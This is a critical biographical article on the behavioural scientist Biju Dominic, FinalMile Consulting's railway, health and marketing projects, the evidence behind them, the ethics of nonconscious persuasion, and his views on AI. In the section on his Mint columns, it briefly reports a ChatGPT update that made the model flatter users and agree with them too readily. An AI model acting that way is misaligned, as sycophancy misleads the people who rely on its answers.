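# Biju Dominic: behavioural scientist, co-founder of FinalMile Consulting and Mint columnist

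## From advertising to FinalMile and Fractal

Biju Dominic is an Indian behavioural-science consultant who works on persuading people to do things such as take their medicine, repay a loan or stay off a railway track. He began in advertising, left in 2007 to co-found FinalMile Consulting (often written Final Mile), and is now chief evangelist of Fractal, the AI and analytics company that bought FinalMile in 2018. He has also written a column for the Indian business newspaper Mint. His book *MicroStimuli* (Dominic, 2026), which Penguin's business imprint published in April, sets out the approach he developed, which relies on nonconscious cues placed in the last second before an action.

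Dominic trained in engineering and marketing, and his interest in AI starts from what people do with a machine's answers. In *Why More Information Won't Make Better Decisions*, an extract from the book, Dominic (2026) discusses large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. He argues that the flood of information from them will not improve human decisions, because the brain evolved to save energy and discards most information. If he is right, a correct answer from a chatbot can leave behaviour unchanged. His employer sells AI and behavioural science together, so it benefits from the view that AI needs behavioural science. The view may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

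### Education and the agency years

Most of the dates in Dominic's career come from his own accounts. The fullest list is in Stackforce's *Biju Dominic*, a first-person profile that the recruitment site copied. He took a degree in mechanical engineering at the College of Engineering, Trivandrum, and then, from 1988 to 1990, a postgraduate diploma in management at the Xavier Institute of Management, Bhubaneswar. Fractal's company biography, *Biju Dominic*, lists the diploma as an MBA in marketing and human resources development, probably because Indian business schools outside the university system have long awarded diplomas as the equivalent of an MBA.

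He worked at the agency Lintas India from January 1995 to January 2001, then at Mudra Communications, part of the DDB network, as a vice president until January 2007. He was chief executive of DMA Branding from February to November 2007. *Biju Dominic*, a biography from BITS Design School, which he advises, lists the same employers and years. It differs from his own profile only in giving his rank at Lintas as assistant vice president rather than associate vice president.

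Sources differ on how long Dominic worked in advertising. Penguin's *Biju Dominic* and the interviewer in Branding in Asia's *Biju Dominic on the Final Second Before Action* give seventeen years, while Fractal and Dominic's own profile give eighteen. The posts he lists add up to just under thirteen. Either total would mean he started around 1990, straight after Bhubaneswar, but his profile lists no employer between 1990 and 1995, and neither total comes with a named employer for those years. Penguin also gives his whole career as thirty-six years, which implies the same start date if counted back from 2026. Seventeen years fits the calendar, and counting both the first and last years gives eighteen.

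### What he found wanting in advertising

A conventional campaign is meant to make people who see a thirty-second commercial remember the brand, think well of it and eventually buy it. Agencies can check the early steps with surveys of recall and attitude. But Dominic told Branding in Asia that advertising builds awareness and rarely leads to purchase and continued use, a shortfall he called the "awareness–action gap". He also criticised surveys and focus groups for collecting the reasons people give for their behaviour, which he thinks have little to do with its causes. He would have marketers reverse the usual order by changing behaviour first and letting attitudes follow.

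In *Write Effective Love Letters*, the newsletter writer Abhijit Bhaduri recounts that a senior Indian Railways official told Dominic in 2007 that trains were hitting sixteen people a day on Mumbai's tracks. The victims could see the trains coming. The railway had already tried signs, police patrols and campaigns that showed people dying. FinalMile later took on the problem.

The railway case is good evidence that a warning can fail with people who already know the danger, but much weaker evidence about advertising in general. A soap commercial does not have to persuade everyone who remembers it, because a small rise in sales can pay for the campaign, and Dominic gave the interviewer no sales figures to show that campaigns usually miss even that. His own recommendations also still draw on traditional advertising. In *The invisible hand*, an article for Fractal's magazine, he advises online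 sellers to use product images that call up a shopper's past feelings about the brand, and years of ordinary advertising are one obvious source of such feelings. His other standing argument, that smartphones have left brands only seconds to make their case, must be a later addition, because few people in India owned a smartphone in 2007.

### The science he turned to

Behavioural economics is the study of how people's choices depart from those of a fully informed, consistent decision-maker. Some of these departures come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that let people decide quickly with little information. Much of this decision-making happens through nonconscious processing, which is brain activity that shapes perception and choice without the person being aware of it. A nudge draws on both to change behaviour by altering how a choice is presented, without banning options or greatly changing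 their cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term and called the setting in which people choose the "choice architecture".

One of Dominic's own examples combines the four ideas. Many people in India chew paan, a mixture of betel leaf and often tobacco, and spit the red juice on walls and staircases despite fines and notices. Dominic observes that they don't do this in Kolkata Metro stations. According to him, passengers enter a bright, orderly, spotless place and unconsciously assume that people do not spit there. They are using a mental shortcut, inferring the rule from their surroundings, and an operator who keeps the walls clean to encourage this is nudging them. Dominic adds that the metro has no extraordinary enforcement. But he cites no measurements, and metro stations differ from streets in other ways (tickets, staff, a short wait)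 that might partly explain the clean walls.

He makes large claims for the nonconscious part. *The 20-Watt Brain vs. The Megawatt LLM*, a write-up of a conversation with him in the Indian business publication Founding Fuel, says that the brain takes in 11 million bits of data, of which 77 reach consciousness, a ratio of about 143,000 to one. The Week (2026), an Indian news magazine, reported the ratio from the same book as a million to one. Bhaduri's claim that nonconscious processes make 99.99 per cent of human decisions does not follow from either ratio. Nearly all of those bits are raw sensation, such as the pressure of a chair or the edge of the visual field, and no decision depends on them. A person could filter out almost all of them and still choose a job or a mortgage by deliberate thought.

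Dominic's example of the sprinter has a similar flaw. Athletics officials treat a start less than 100 milliseconds after the gun as false, and he thinks that in such a start the runner's brain reacted before the runner consciously heard anything. But the rule assumes that nobody can react to a sound that fast, so the runner must have guessed. These flaws don't undermine the modest version of his claim, widely accepted by psychologists, that much everyday behaviour happens without deliberation.

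In 2007 behavioural science was well established as a field of research, but hardly anyone practised it as a trade. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published their main papers on heuristics in the 1970s, and Kahneman had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* did not appear until 2008, and the British government set up its Behavioural Insights Team, the first well-known "nudge unit", in 2010. Companies were only starting to use the research. The consultant Will Leach, who joined PepsiCo in 2009, told a podcast by Casual Films that the company was investing heavily in neuroscience and behavioural economics, and that it was very early days for both. India's government followed later, when, according to WHO's *Professor Pavan Mamidi*, a behavioural economist led the creation of its first nudge unit at NITI Aayog, a policy body founded in 2015.

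### FinalMile and Behaviour Architecture

Dominic started the firm with three colleagues, and The Week reported that all of them left their jobs to do it. In his profile he gives only their first names, Ram, Anand and Anurag. Ram is Ram Prasad. According to Sunnylands' *Ram Prasad*, he had worked at Unilever, Wipro and the agencies DDB and Lowe, and he built up the firm's practice in global health, sanitation and safety before taking charge of its American business. Anurag is Anurag Vaish, whose earlier employers included De Beers, Wipro, Bharti Telecom and the market-research company IMRB, according to Fractal.

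Penguin, Fractal's biography and Dominic himself date FinalMile's founding to 2007, but Fractal (2018), which announced the purchase, gives 2008. Dominic's job at DMA Branding ended in November 2007, and he counts his time as FinalMile's chief executive from January 2008, so the partners most likely agreed on the firm in late 2007 and opened for business in early 2008.

They called their practice Behaviour Architecture, which combined neuroscience, behavioural economics and design to change behaviour. The first two supply a hypothesis about why people act as they do, and design turns it into something a person encounters at the moment of acting, such as a sign, a sound or a form. Founding Fuel's *Biju Dominic* describes a team of industrial and graphic designers, architects, decision-science specialists and business managers. They also developed a research method called Ethnolab.

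Sources differ on who developed Behaviour Architecture. Manthan, an Indian forum for public talks, introduced Dominic as its pioneer, Fractal credits Vaish with developing it, and Sunnylands gives Prasad a key role in building it. It is safest to treat it as the founders' joint work. Fractal also calls FinalMile the world's first design and strategy firm based on behavioural sciences, but this claim rests on the company's word. The dates make it clear enough that the firm was early. By December 2017 it had offices in Mumbai and Chicago, and the Behavioral Grooves podcast episode *Using Behavioral Science to Save Lives with Anurag Vaish,TheFinalMile* described it as one of the largest behavioural-science consultancies in the world.

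### The sale to Fractal

Fractal, founded in 2000, helps large companies use their data to make decisions. Its first client was an Indian financial institution, for which it built models that could approve or reject a loan application within thirty minutes, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Its main product today is Cogentiq, a platform on which corporate clients run AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

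Fractal announced on 14 March 2018 that it was acquiring FinalMile, its partner for about a year. The technology journalist Larry Dignan reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. He dated the partnership to 2007 but must have meant 2017, since he also wrote that FinalMile was founded in 2008.

Fractal wanted a way to act on its predictions. A statistical model can identify customers who are likely to stop paying their premiums, but the company using it may still not know how to keep them paying. The analyst Brandon Purcell, in a comment that Fractal has republished, described customer analytics as half the battle and putting the findings to use as the other half, and gave this as the reason for the purchase. Srikanth Velamakanni, then Fractal's group chief executive, gave another reason in the announcement, saying that AI products need a better understanding of human behaviour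 if people are to find them easy to use. Dominic expected data and AI to suggest better hypotheses about why people behave as they do. Velamakanni and Dominic were expressing hopes on the day of the announcement, and neither quantified them. Eight years later, Fractal still describes its mission as reshaping business "through AI and behavioral science".

Fractal had about 1,200 employees when it bought FinalMile and more than 5,800 in March 2026. It reported revenue of 32,997 million rupees for the year to that month. Its shares began trading publicly on 16 February 2026, opening 2.67 per cent below the issue price on India's National Stock Exchange and at the issue price on the Bombay exchange, as Business Today (2026) reported. The offering was worth US$314 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Fractal Analytics on US$314 Million IPO* (2026). Fractal's *Annual Return (other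 than OPCs and Small Companies)* (2026), filed with the Indian authorities, lists Final Mile Consulting LLC as a wholly owned subsidiary but lists no Indian company of that name.

### His titles, then and now

Dominic was FinalMile's chief executive in 2018, according to Fractal's announcement that year, and is now its chairman, according to Fractal's current biography. The date of the change, May 2020, comes from his own profile, which lists him as FinalMile's chief executive from January 2008 until then and as Fractal's chief evangelist since. BITS Design School instead lists him as FinalMile's chairman from 2008 to 2020, under a heading that calls him its current chief executive. Founding Fuel's author page also still calls him co-founder and chief executive, but is probably out of date.

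The byline on Dominic's article in Fractal's magazine reads "Chairman and Chief Evangelist, Fractal", which could suggest that he chairs the parent company. The biography at the foot of the same article correctly describes him as chief evangelist of Fractal and chairman of FinalMile. Fractal's chairman is Rohan Haldea, a partner at the investment firm Apax, and Dominic was not among the nine directors that Fractal listed as of March 2026.

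"Chief evangelist" is a technology-industry title for someone who promotes a company's ideas in public. Fractal describes the job only vaguely, as "playing the new game" where human and machine intelligence meet. The book, his articles for the company magazine and his interviews about persuasion and AI give a better idea of what he does. He has also contributed to the work itself. In Stackforce's copy of his profile, he writes that his team at Fractal developed the concept of MicroStimuli. That would place it after the 2018 sale, but according to The Week, he formed the idea before he left advertising.

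## FinalMile's methods and projects, and the evidence for them

FinalMile's staff watch people at the place where they act, work out which emotion governs the behaviour and design a cue for that moment. Dominic now calls such cues MicroStimuli, and the publisher's page for his book applies the name to nineteen years of projects, many of them older than the name. The journalist Samanth Subramanian called the firm's early cues nudges in *Mind games to stop death on the tracks*, and a later podcast page on Hubhopper used the name "Non-Conscious Design" for the practice. The old projects can illustrate Dominic's theory, but they are weak tests of it, because he gave it its present form after he knew their results.

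### The bell at the freezer

A project for an ice-cream manufacturer shows the steps. According to a favourable review, The Week's *This book decodes the complex science of human behaviour*, the company had excellent advertising and attractive discounts but disappointing sales. FinalMile's team visited supermarkets and saw children run to the freezer while adults picked up a pack and put it back. The moment of action was therefore the few seconds when adults held the pack. Using Ethnolab, the team concluded that adults mainly felt guilt in those seconds. It looked for a happier memory to displace the guilt and chose the bell of the ice-cream vendor who used to cycle through the neighbourhood. The company played the sound where people bought the ice cream, and sales rose by 55 per cent.

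The review doesn't say over what period sales rose, what the rise was compared with or who measured it. Ice-cream sales can easily rise by half between a cool month and a hot one. Even if the bell caused the rise, nostalgia may not be the reason, since any unexpected sound makes shoppers look at the freezer. A supermarket chain could test both points cheaply by playing the vendor's bell in a third of its shops, an unrelated chime in another third and nothing in the rest over the same weeks.

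Reviewers have not challenged Dominic on such points. The Week mainly asked for a sequel with more detailed instructions for readers who want to change their own habits. The Deccan Herald's notice repeats the publisher's biography of him almost word for word.

### How Ethnolab works

Dominic distrusts surveys and offers Ethnolab as the alternative. He told Branding in Asia that it involves observing what people do, but the published descriptions suggest a less direct method, a game in which players choose what a fictional person would do.

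The clearest account of FinalMile's methods comes from an HIV study in Tanzania, *Developing a framework for cash transfer programs that foster sustained economic empowerment* (Gangaramany, Balvanz and colleagues, 2021). It examined why young women enter sexual relationships in exchange for money or goods, which raises their risk of infection. Many of the women were in a programme that paid them about $31 every three months. The researchers, some of them FinalMile staff, first interviewed 61 people to find the points where a decision could go well or badly, such as needing capital for a small business. They turned each point into a question, such as what would encourage a woman to borrow from a savings group. For that question they wrote three possible answers: she is confident of repaying, she trusts the group and its treasurer, or she is willing to take risks. They then built a short illustrated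 story around the choice, with a heroine of the same age and means as the game's players.

Five women at a time then played a board game called "Flowers and Thorns" for about ninety minutes. Whenever a player landed on a thorn, all five watched a story and voted in secret for the answer they expected most of the group to pick. The majority's answer won. They discussed the story while it was still fresh. The researchers analysed the discussions using appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a few quick judgements: how much something matters, what will follow from it, whether one can cope and what other people will think. A designer who knows which judgement holds someone back has an idea of what a cue must change.

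Surana, Prasad and colleagues (2025) explain the indirect design in *Exploring joint decision-making and family dynamics to identify barriers and enablers*. They cite a study in Zambia in which 97 per cent of mothers said they would probably or definitely have their newborn sons circumcised, which lowers a man's risk of HIV, but only 11 per cent brought their sons back to the clinic for the procedure. Asking about other people makes an embarrassing answer easier to give, and the game is supposed to bring players closer to the "hot", emotional state in which they would make the decision.

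The gap between 97 and 11 shows that surveys can mislead, but not that the game is more accurate. A player who wins by matching the majority has a reason to give the conventional answer, which is close to the bias the designers wanted to remove. Researchers could test the game by comparing players' answers with what the same people did some months later, but neither study set out to do this.

Both studies produced findings that a health programme could use. In Zambia, where 150 boys and young men and 180 caregivers played the game, families held back because they feared the pain, doubted the safety of the operation, or were unsure whether the other generation would agree to it. In Tanzania, the researchers concluded that cash was unlikely to bring lasting independence to women who had no plan for supporting themselves. *Understanding drivers of family planning in rural northern India* used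 the same kind of game with people discussing contraception, and *Categorizing and assessing comprehensive drivers of provider behavior* used it with health workers. All four are peer-reviewed studies of why people behave as they do, not trials of whether a FinalMile cue changed their behaviour or prevented an HIV infection.

### Deaths at Wadala

The firm's best-documented attempt to change behaviour began in 2009 near Wadala, a station on Mumbai's Harbour Line. Dominic had learned about the deaths on the tracks while teaching at the railway's staff college, and FinalMile worked unpaid, according to the economists Vivek Dehejia and Rupa Subramanya, in *Why Do People Make The Risky Choice of Crossing a Railway Line?*

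Two FinalMile employees, Satish Krishnamurthy and Jayal Shroff, watched people cross the tracks at an average of 25 a minute. Krishnamurthy also read the stationmaster's register of deaths. He found that more people died in daylight than he had expected, and that they died at places where few people crossed. At busy places, somebody would shout "gaadi" (train) and warn the rest. Sana Rafiq writes in the World Bank's *Saving Lives with a Bucket of Yellow Paint* that FinalMile also found more accidents at stations where people could see the trains better, perhaps because a clear view made them less careful. Fractal's *Reduce deaths on Mumbai's railway tracks* reports that men made up about 60 per cent of those crossing but 90 per cent of the dead. If so, a man who crossed was about six times as likely to die as a woman who did.

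FinalMile designed three measures, and all of them were in place by early 2010.

- **Yellow sleepers.** People tend to see a large object as moving more slowly than a small one at the same speed, which Shroff called the Leibowitz hypothesis. Fractal puts the error at up to 40 per cent. A train 200 metres away at 60 miles an hour arrives in about seven and a half seconds, but someone who makes that error expects to have more than twelve. The team painted groups of sleepers, the crossbeams under the rails, bright yellow so that people could judge the speed by how quickly the groups vanished beneath the train.
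- **A new horn pattern.** Drivers gave two short blasts instead of one long one when they passed a board placed ahead of the crossing point. Shroff's reason was the "cocktail party effect": people can follow only one conversation at a time, and in the same way may notice only one of two trains on adjacent tracks. Fractal gives another reason, that attention peaks in the silence between two notes. Thieves took the first metal boards, so the team made new ones out of something not worth stealing.
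- **A frightening photograph.** At the two spots where people were most tempted to cross, the team put up a life-size, three-panel picture of a man (an actor) as a train runs him over. Krishnamurthy wanted it to call up fear before the urge to run took over.

The speed illusion is unlikely to be the whole cause of the deaths, since it presumably affects women as much as men. Overconfidence, which FinalMile also blamed, fits the sixfold difference between the sexes better, but yellow paint does little to reduce overconfidence.

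Deaths at one Mumbai station fell from 40 in 2009 to 10 in 2010, according to *Trespass Prevention on Mumbai Suburban Railway* by Rajendra Kumar Verma (2013), a senior railway official. Verma does not name the station, but it is almost certainly Wadala, and Fractal claims the same 75 per cent fall for its pilot. Dehejia and Subramanya split the 2010 total into nine deaths in the first half of the year and one in the second. The counts probably come from railway and police records, which is reassuring because deaths can be measured more reliably than attitudes. But nobody reported deaths at an untreated site for comparison, and the published count stops after a year. Verma also credits the whole fall to the yellow paint, although the horn and the photograph were introduced at the same time and their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

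Subramanian gives a much higher starting figure of a dozen or so deaths near Wadala every month, or about 150 a year. Both figures could be right if 40 people a year died at the treated spot and 150 along the whole stretch around the station. He wrote that eight stations, including Wadala, accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the city's track-crossing deaths. The Ministry of Railways' *Accidents on Rail Tracks* (2012) counted 2,307 deaths on Mumbai's suburban tracks in 2009, which would mean up to about 180 on average for each of the eight. Whether a count covers the spot or the whole stretch matters because a frightening photograph may just send people to cross a few hundred metres further on. The published accounts don't include a before-and-after count for the whole stretch, which would show whether that happened.

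### How much of the fall could be luck

Fractal itself reports that some railway officials doubted the measures could have caused such a large fall. One reason for doubt is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. For example, four crossings that each average ten deaths a year might by chance have 6, 9, 11 and 14 this year. A railway that treats the worst one should expect about ten deaths there next year, a fall of 29 per cent, even if the treatment does nothing.

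Chance can explain only part of the fall in deaths at Wadala. If the true average was 25 deaths a year and the deaths were independent of each other, the count would be between about 15 and 35 in nineteen years out of twenty, so a year of 40 followed by a year of 10 would be very unlikely. Fractal describes 40 as the average for the site, and if that average covers several years, chance explains even less of the fall. The general trend also explains little. Deaths across the suburban network fell by 7 per cent in 2010, to 2,152, and a fall of that size would have taken Wadala from 40 to 37.

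So something probably did change at Wadala, but the two halves of 2010 suggest that the three measures were not the only change. They were in place all year, yet nine of the ten deaths fell in one half. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in fifty. People may have needed months to respond, but a cue that works in milliseconds should not need months. Policing, fencing or record-keeping at the site may also have changed.

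### The later railway sites

Western Railway, which runs one half of Mumbai's suburban network, adopted the paint, horns and photographs at some of its dangerous spots. It also built boundary walls and more than 26 kilometres of track dividers, and posted guards at ten places. Verma reported about 20 per cent fewer trespassing accidents in 2012–13 than in the year before, and predicted a fall of about 75 per cent once all the measures were in place. The 20 per cent fall reflects all these measures together, and the prediction seems to apply the Wadala figure to the rest of the line. Fractal claims falls of 40 to 70 per cent at five further sites, while Rafiq gives four sites and a fall of up to 71 per cent. Neither gives the number of deaths, which makes the percentages hard to judge.

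Central Railway, which runs the other half, tried the measures again a decade after Wadala. In January 2019 the railways minister, Piyush Goyal, had told both railways to re-examine the 2009 proposals, according to an Indian Express report reposted in Muffett (2019), *Deaths on tracks*. His order suggests that the earlier expansion had been limited. FinalMile's measures were installed between Thane and Kalwa that March. The Hindu's *Mumbai company cuts track trespassing at its root* gives 88 deaths at six points from January to November 2018, and 27 from March to August 2019. The monthly average fell from 8 to 4.5, or by 44 per cent.

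Dominic told the newspaper that this stretch was selected because it was among the worst for such deaths. Regression to the mean is therefore a more serious worry here than at Wadala, where the fall in deaths was much larger. The two periods also cover different months, and six months is a short follow-up. The Hindu took its figures from the firm. Mumbai Live's *Central Railways claim Deaths due to trespassing down by 44 per cent* credits the same result to railway officials but counts eight locations. The Hindu also reports a fall of 88 per cent "in the vulnerable spots" but gives no death count for those spots.

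In the same interview Dominic said that trespassing "is not an infrastructure problem, but it is a behavioural problem". His own survey partly contradicts this, since he found that people crossed to reach a toilet, a road or, at Thakurli, a temple, and a toilet on their side of the line would remove one of those reasons. He accepts that infrastructure has a place, and the railways have since built a lot of it. The Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Suburban Rail Safety Boost* describes a project at 34 high-risk locations with 27 new footbridges and more than 40 kilometres of walls and fencing. Between 2009 and 2024 deaths fell by about half on Western Railway and by about 40 per cent on Central Railway, according to Mumbai Live. The railways added many bridges, escalators and extra trains over those years, so nobody can say how much of the fall, if any, FinalMile caused.

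### Insurance and walking

There is much less evidence for the other projects. FinalMile worked with an insurance company that The Week calls "morally-compromised", and Manthan lists the aim as integrity among sales staff. The publisher describes the problem as mis-selling, or selling people policies that do not suit them. None of the three sources gives a result, a comparison group or a time period. Obvious measures would have been customer complaints or the share of new policies that customers cancel within a year.

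The firm tried to get people in Dubai to exercise by linking walking with growing a rose. Dominic describes what may be the same project in Fractal's magazine. It was for an unnamed government health agency in a hot, humid place where 65 per cent of people were overweight or obese. Fractal's app prompted each user to do 1 per cent more than the day before, and sent the prompt just before the time when that person was usually most active. Someone who met every target would be walking twice as far after seventy days and 38 times as far after a year, so the targets must have had an upper limit. Neither account reports how much more people walked, how long they kept it up or how they compared with people who had no app.

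### What trials of nudges have found

Analyses that combine many studies of nudges give some idea of how large an effect to expect. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. They also found signs of publication bias, which makes the average too high because journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

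In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by collecting the trials of two American nudge units, published or not. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Those are increases of about 8 and 33 per cent relative to the control groups. FinalMile's headline figures are a 55 per cent rise in sales and a 75 per cent fall in deaths.

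A practitioner can fairly reply that an average mixes good nudges with bad ones. Many of the nudge units' trials changed the wording of a letter or an email, whereas FinalMile spent weeks at one stretch of track and designed its cues around what it saw there. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied considerably between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero. This reply is persuasive for the railway project, because the designers had a known error of perception to correct and a precise place to correct it. It is less persuasive as a defence of the method in general. Nudge units also adapt their messages to local conditions, and a consultancy chooses which of its projects to talk about, so an outsider cannot tell how many attempts failed for each success like the ice-cream bell.

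Better evidence would not be expensive. A railway with ten bad crossings could pick five at random to treat this year, compare them with the other five, and treat those next year.

### Persuasion without consent

The book opens with the question of whether it is ethical to influence people without their conscious awareness. The objection is that people can't reject a cue they don't notice, as they could an argument. For example, a shopper whose guilt fades at the sound of a bell doesn't know that anyone was trying to persuade her.

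When Branding in Asia raised this with Dominic, he said that using nonconscious processes "is not manipulation" but a responsible use of neuroscience to improve lives. He granted that MicroStimuli, like any invention, can be used for bad ends, and argued that people who understand the method can spot others misusing it. His answer defends using the method for good purposes but does not resolve the question of consent.

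Thaler and Sunstein have a better answer, which is that designers cannot avoid influencing choices, since a freezer has to stand somewhere and a horn has to make some sound. But designers can use only the cues that they would be willing to explain and defend in public. Telling people about a cue need not stop it from working. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, told people that the pre-selected option on a form about end-of-life care was there to influence them, and it still influenced their choices.

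The yellow sleepers pass this test easily. Verma reports that Western Railway was making the public aware of the bands, which give anyone about to cross a truer idea of the train's speed. The bell is a harder case. Few ice-cream companies would want a notice on the freezer explaining that the bell is there to make parents feel less guilty, and the guilt may reflect what parents really think about their child's diet. Dominic also writes in the book that he pitched a chocolate brand the idea of finding the moments when people's glucose levels drop and advertising to them then. Someone trying to eat less sugar would have good reason to object.

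A cue is harder to explain publicly when it arrives on a phone, because each user may get a different message at a different time and nobody else sees it. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by banning AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A reminder to take a walk falls far short of that, and the ban does not apply to a bell on a freezer because the bell is not an AI system.

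## The Mint column and Dominic's views on AI

In *Why we do what we do is hard to grasp*, Dominic (2025) recalled an article he wrote for Mint just after the 2008 financial crisis. In it he asked why so many intelligent people with access to good information had made such terrible mistakes. He returns to this question in his argument about AI, which is that better answers will not by themselves produce better decisions.

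The crisis is a doubtful example of good information failing, because much of the information was bad. The American government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Many lenders also sold their loans on and kept the fees, so a loan that was bad for the financial system could still make sense for the person who made it. Bad information and lenders' incentives both offer explanations of the crisis that don't involve the nonconscious brain.

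### "Behaviour By Brain"

In the same column, published on 17 April 2025, Dominic said he had been writing "Behaviour By Brain" for nine years. The series therefore began in about 2016, two years before an AI company bought his firm. He said he had taken up questions such as why trains hit people in Mumbai every day, how to motivate every citizen to take both doses of a covid vaccine, and how to keep AI "human-centric" so that it serves humanity.

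He put the number of people hit by trains at 10 to 12 a day. The Ministry of Railways' count of deaths on the suburban tracks in 2009 works out at about six a day, and deaths have fallen since. His figure may include people who survived.

Dominic connects these subjects through the idea that data analytics can tell us what people are doing but not why. This is true of records that a company merely collects, such as a list of customers who stopped paying, but less true of experiments. An online shop that shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors learns which version causes more sales, even if nobody can explain the result. An explanation becomes useful when the shop wants to know whether the same change would work elsewhere.

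### Winning users and preventing misuse

Dominic (2025), in *Only human-centred AI can charm humans to adopt it*, began with the comparison of AI to fire, the wheel and electricity. He expected some people to use AI for harm, as some always have with new technology. He then described "containment", a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to combine technical, social and legal mechanisms that could control, limit or close down AI at any stage of its development or use. One of the benefits he named was a DeepMind weather model that is more accurate than the leading European one, which he thought would help farmers and fishermen prepare for bad weather.

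According to the column's subheading, the AI industry should learn from carmakers how to focus on the consumer and change perceptions. Carmakers were good at making people want cars but much slower to make cars safe. The United States introduced federal safety standards only in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader had embarrassed the industry. AI also had more obvious difficulties than attracting users when the column appeared in January 2025. OpenAI had announced the month before that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users.

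"Human-centred" in the January headline describes AI that people will want to adopt, while "human-centric" in April describes AI that is good for humanity. People can want to adopt a product that isn't good for humanity. Later that April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days and later admitted that users in early tests had seemed to like it.

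Dominic said more about safeguards in *5 Ways Ai is going to Reshape Business with Biju Dominic*, an undated interview on the website of Kryterion, a company that runs professional exams. He argued that business leaders should set boundaries for AI before governments legislate, and said that Fractal was among the first firms to develop an ethical approach. He didn't say when it did so, and Google and Microsoft had both published AI principles by 2018. He also said that helping clients write their own ethical frameworks is a significant part of Fractal's business, so Fractal earns money from the kind of self-regulation he recommends. Companies can adopt rules sooner than governments can pass laws, but they can also drop those rules when a competitor operates without them.

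In the interview, the book extract and his talk with Founding Fuel, Dominic's concerns about AI are whether people will misuse it and whether it will help them make decisions. He does not discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, the effect on jobs, or the power of the few companies that build the largest models. This focus follows from his view of AI as a tool, with the person using it as the difficult part. He told Kryterion that his team brings AI into a project after understanding the human decision, to make the work more effective.

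Fractal also says he believes that a better understanding of the brain will lead to better machines. The idea has some historical basis, since early researchers modelled artificial neural networks loosely on nerve cells. But the LLMs he writes about improved mainly because companies trained a design meant for translation on far more text with far more computing power. Discoveries about the brain played little part.

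### The argument from 20 watts

Dominic makes his fullest case about AI in the extract from *MicroStimuli* that Founding Fuel published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and evolved to process only the information it needs.
2. It saves energy by taking shortcuts, so most decisions repeat past choices within seconds or less.
3. A new technology does not change this.
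4. LLMs produce long, detailed answers even to simple questions.
5. People will therefore not read those answers when they make routine decisions, and LLMs can influence human decisions only if they first distil what they know.

Good evidence supports the second half of step 2. Wendy Wood and colleagues (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, had students record once an hour what they were doing and classed about 43 per cent of it as habit. Amanda Rebar and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, used phone prompts and found that habit triggered about 65 per cent of actions.

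Saving energy is a poor explanation for it, though. The brain uses about 20 watts, nearly all of it whether or not a person is thinking hard. Marcus Raichle and Mark Mintun (2006), in *Brain Work and Brain Imaging*, concluded that a demanding task usually raises consumption by less than 5 per cent, or one watt. An hour of careful thought would then use less than one extra kilocalorie, a fraction of what a single peanut contains. A limited energy supply may have restricted how much the brain can do at once, but a shopper in a hurry is saving time. Reading a thousand-word answer takes about four minutes, which is longer than almost anyone wants to spend choosing soap.

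The more serious problem is in step 5, where Dominic moves from "day-to-day routine decisions" to human decisions in general. People rarely consult a chatbot about something they do by habit. They ask about things habit hasn't settled, such as a strange rash, a job offer or a form they don't understand. His argument is therefore strongest for choices that people would not bring to a chatbot.

### Where the figures come from

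Founding Fuel reports from Dominic's conversation about the book that 11 million bits reach the brain and 77 reach consciousness, but omits that these are rates per second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Both figures match a table by the German physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, which the Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders reproduced in *The User Illusion*. Dominic quotes that book in the extract.

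| Sense | Bits per second entering | Bits per second reaching consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 10,000,000 | 40 |
| Touch | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Hearing | 100,000 | 30 |
| Smell | 100,000 | 1 |
| Taste | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | 11,201,000 | 77 |

The 77 is only a sum, and it assumes that someone can attend to all five senses at full capacity at once, which is implausible. The Week's much higher ratio, a million to one, may not be the reviewer's mistake, because Nørretranders also quotes a 1965 lecture in which another physiologist, Dietrich Trincker, gave the same figure.

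Matthan (2025) gives different figures in *Biases serve a human purpose*, a Mint column published two weeks after Dominic's. He writes that people take in 10 million bits and consciously process 50. He also draws a different lesson, arguing that because people need mental shortcuts to cope with so much data, we should not demand that AI be free of all bias, but should aim to minimise the harm it does.

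More recently, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimated a far larger gap in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They calculated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people act at a rate of about 10, a ratio of 100 million to one. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. Zheng and Meister measured what people can do with information, not what they are aware of, so their 10 does not directly replace the 77. The estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, but Dominic's argument would be the same with any of them, because it needs only the undisputed fact that people can take in a small part of what is in front of them.

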